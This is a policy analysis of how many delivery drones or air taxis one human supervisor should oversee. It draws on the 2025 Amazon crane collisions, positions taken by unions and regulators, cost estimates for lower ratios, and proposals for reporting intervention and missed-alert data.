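On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database, reproduces the factual report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents. Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the surrounding rooftops twice a day. They found no obstructions at 6:58 that morning, but a construction crew put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone departed at 9:47 on a route about 200 feet above the ground and hit the crane's boom at 9:49. The database's entry for the second drone lists its collision at about 9:58. Nobody was hurt, but a battery caught fire.

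A lower ratio probably wouldn't have saved the first drone, since a supervisor with nothing else to watch might not have known about the crane either. But if the second drone flew the same route at the same speed, it took off about seven minutes after the first crash, so a prompt pause in take-offs would have kept it on the ground. The factual report on the first collision doesn't mention the supervisor, the ratio or any alert. The supervisor may have missed the loss of the first drone, or noticed it without suspecting an obstacle.

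Other failures leave no time for a supervisor to help. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) describes two test crashes in Oregon in December 2024, after a software update made the drones' sensors more likely to mistake rain for the ground. The drones shut down their propellers at more than 200 feet. A fall from that height takes about four seconds, so even a supervisor at a 1:1 ratio could not have saved the drone, only grounded the rest of the fleet. But the same update could have brought down many drones in one rainstorm, and tests that focus on one problem at a time don't cover that case.

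Two later accidents involved cables. In the first, in Texas in November 2025, an Amazon drone landed itself with only minor damage, and FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that Amazon tests its emergency landing system with fog and obstructed landing zones. In November 2026, another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). Nobody on the ground was injured (Carmody, 2026, *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*). The FAA and the NTSB are investigating while delivery companies continue to expand (Aviation Week, 2026, *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*). So far, there is no public evidence that supervision contributed to the Detroit crash.

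Amazon's quick return to service in Arizona could support either side. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that the company paused deliveries the day after the crane collisions and planned to resume the day after that, following an internal review. Amazon may have understood the cause quickly, or it may have rushed. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because the federal investigations had barely begun.

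### Why higher ratios may be reasonable

None of these crashes injured anyone, and a delivery drone has nobody on board, so a company can learn from mistakes that would be unacceptable with passengers. But this argument depends on the drones staying small. The proposed Part 108 rule would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds, and the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, wants to keep anything above 55 pounds from flying over people until there is more safety data.

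The crashes also suggest that better obstacle detection would prevent more damage than giving each operator fewer aircraft. Adams and colleagues argue that the number of aircraft is the wrong measure. They say the theory that performance falls as the number rises comes from work on ground robots in the early 2010s and doesn't suit highly autonomous drones. Even if they are right about workload, the number still determines how many aircraft a late reaction can affect.

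The FAA has also expanded permission to fly in steps. Its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) gives a timeline from the first exemptions in 2014, through the small-drone rule in 2016, to exemptions for BVLOS flight in 2023. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment on Part 108 published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the rule would only formalise what waivers already allow and has strong safety margins. Past waivers are useful evidence if regulators collected good data under them, but without such data, expanding permission gradually only postpones the risk.

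### What pilots' unions and regulators want

Not all pilots' unions demand one pilot per drone. *Safe Small Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Operating Rules* (2020), from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), would require advance written authorisation from the regulator before a remote pilot could fly more than one small drone, much as the United States and Australia already do. It also calls for limits on working hours and for alerts that pilots can see and hear. IFALPA's current page on the subject, *Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, still lists the small-drone rules and stresses human oversight.

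The unions are stricter about larger aircraft. Some in the industry want to let one airline pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. IFALPA opposes this and quotes a May 2025 report by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which found that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Under that standard, whoever wants fewer people has to show that safety would be equivalent. If regulators applied the same standard to air taxis, a small test that found no significant difference between ratios would not meet it.

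A dispute over air traffic control is a closer parallel. According to African Pilot (2025), IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association oppose having one controller remotely run several airports at once, because they think there is too little evidence on workload and communication. They accept one controller handling several airports one at a time. A drone supervisor's job combines both arrangements, since the supervisor watches the whole fleet at once but usually helps one aircraft at a time.

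Passengers may be harder to convince than regulators. In Fortune (2024), the head of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union, cites a survey in which nearly 80% of American adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. The union commissioned the survey, and people's feelings aren't evidence of danger, but they could hurt Wisk's ticket sales.

For delivery drones, training is a bigger issue than the ratio. Pilot Institute, a training company, points out that airline dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of approved training, while the proposed flight coordinators would need no certificate (DroneXL, 2025). The transport unions also want a coordinator's first supervised experience to include a real commercial flight.

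Regulators explained their approaches on a panel at the July 2025 working group meeting, which Aptima summarised. The FAA's Tim Beglau said the agency had developed a checklist for Part 108 from research on how people and software handle emergencies, how they share information, and how closely someone must monitor each aircraft. Canada moves from research to special approvals, then to standard operations, then to new rules. New Zealand allows each operator at most three aircraft for agricultural spraying and proposed a trial under instrument flight rules, starting with two aircraft.

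The panel also discussed the risk of putting the supervisor in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This risk grows with the ratio, since someone responsible for 50 drones can't check the software's decisions on each one. The panellists thought highly automated systems must give people regular tasks to maintain their situation awareness, and that this affects how many aircraft they can supervise. Responsible companies also need outside checks. CSIS warns that expanding BVLOS flight without enough inspectors, maintenance standards or enforcement could undermine public confidence.

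### The price of caution

In the illustrative model, halving the number of drones per operator from 50 to 25 adds 65 cents per delivery. That is 3 to 5% of what Zipline charges its business partners, but 16% of Manna's estimated cost. For an air taxi with five seats for sale, going from three aircraft per operator back to one adds about $17 per seat-hour, or $4 to $9 per passenger on a flight of 15 to 30 minutes.

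| Precaution | Extra cost per flight hour | Extra cost per delivery or seat-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drones at 1:50, with 20 more minutes of rest per hour | $1.30 | $0.33 per delivery |
| Drones at 1:25 instead of 1:50 | $2.60 | $0.65 per delivery |
| Drones at 1:20 instead of 1:50 | $3.90 | $0.98 per delivery |
| Air taxis at 1:3 instead of 1:10 | $30 | $6 per seat-hour |
| Air taxis at 1:1 instead of 1:3 | $87 | $17 per seat-hour |

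Giving pilots more rest costs half as much as halving the number of drones each one supervises, and may do more good. In *Building Safer Drone Operations*, Ley and Carnaroli (2026), both former US transport officials, describe pressure on drone companies to maximise flight hours and warn that attention fades when people passively watch automated systems. They cite a 2025 dissertation that found substantial fatigue even in relatively short drone inspection shifts, and recommend rotating crews during long operations. Judging by the Wing trials, giving pilots fewer drones probably wouldn't keep them more alert.

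Limiting the number of aircraft per operator costs least early on, when fleets are small and the evidence for raising the limit is weakest. Staying at one operator per 25 drones instead of one per 50 would cost a delivery company $1.3 million a year if it flew 500,000 hours a year, and $237 million a year if it made a million deliveries a day. For air taxis that each fly 2,000 hours a year, staying at one operator per aircraft instead of one per three would cost $1.7 million a year for ten aircraft and $173 million for 1,000.

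At full scale, a low ratio has to prevent a lot of harm to pay for itself. If a drone crash that badly injures someone costs $10 million, staying at 1:25 would have to prevent about 24 such crashes a year, or one for every 15 million deliveries. If a fatal air taxi crash costs $50 million, keeping 1,000 aircraft at 1:1 would have to prevent three or four such crashes a year, and a service that crashed that often at 1:3 would not stay open. A permanent 1:1 rule is therefore hard to defend on cost alone, but this is a poor argument against starting at 1:1 with ten aircraft while the company collects data.

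### The operating data that would help

Companies could test both sides' claims by recording every event that needs a supervisor. The most useful details are when the problem began, when the software raised an alert, when the supervisor responded, and how many aircraft that supervisor had in the air. If ratios are rising too fast, supervisors with more aircraft should miss a larger share of alerts or respond later, especially when several aircraft need help at once. If the number of aircraft hardly matters, the share of missed alerts and the response times should stay about the same as the ratio rises.

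The rate of interventions per flight hour would show whether software is taking over the work. This rate should fall before a company raises its ratio, unless its supervisors already have plenty of time to spare. A low rate can also mean that supervisors are overlooking problems, so it needs to be reported with the share of alerts they miss. For air taxis, response times to air traffic controllers would be just as important.

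Operating data can grow much faster than test data. If drones needed help once every two flight hours, as in the earlier example, a company flying 500,000 hours a year would record 3,000 interventions in less than five days. But emergencies that occur once in 100,000 flight hours would happen only five times a year, so companies would need to pool their records and rehearse such cases in simulators.

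Comparisons between companies could be misleading, because those with the best software or the calmest weather may also have the highest ratios. A company could make a fairer comparison by randomly assigning some shifts to 1:20 and others to 1:25, with the same software and city. Alert records can't reveal hazards that the software never detected, such as an unexpected crane. Pilot Institute suggested using NASA's voluntary safety reporting system alongside manufacturers' reports. This would let supervisors describe what the alert records leave out.

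The public record has gaps, such as the scores from Wisk's simulation and the driverless car companies' intervention rates. AOPA (2025), which represents aircraft owners and pilots, joined other aviation groups in asking the FAA to publish the data on drone operations and incidents behind its proposed rule. Companies presumably give the FAA some of these figures when they apply for higher ratios. The agency could require companies to report intervention and missed-alert rates before each increase, and publish those rates without revealing how the software works.
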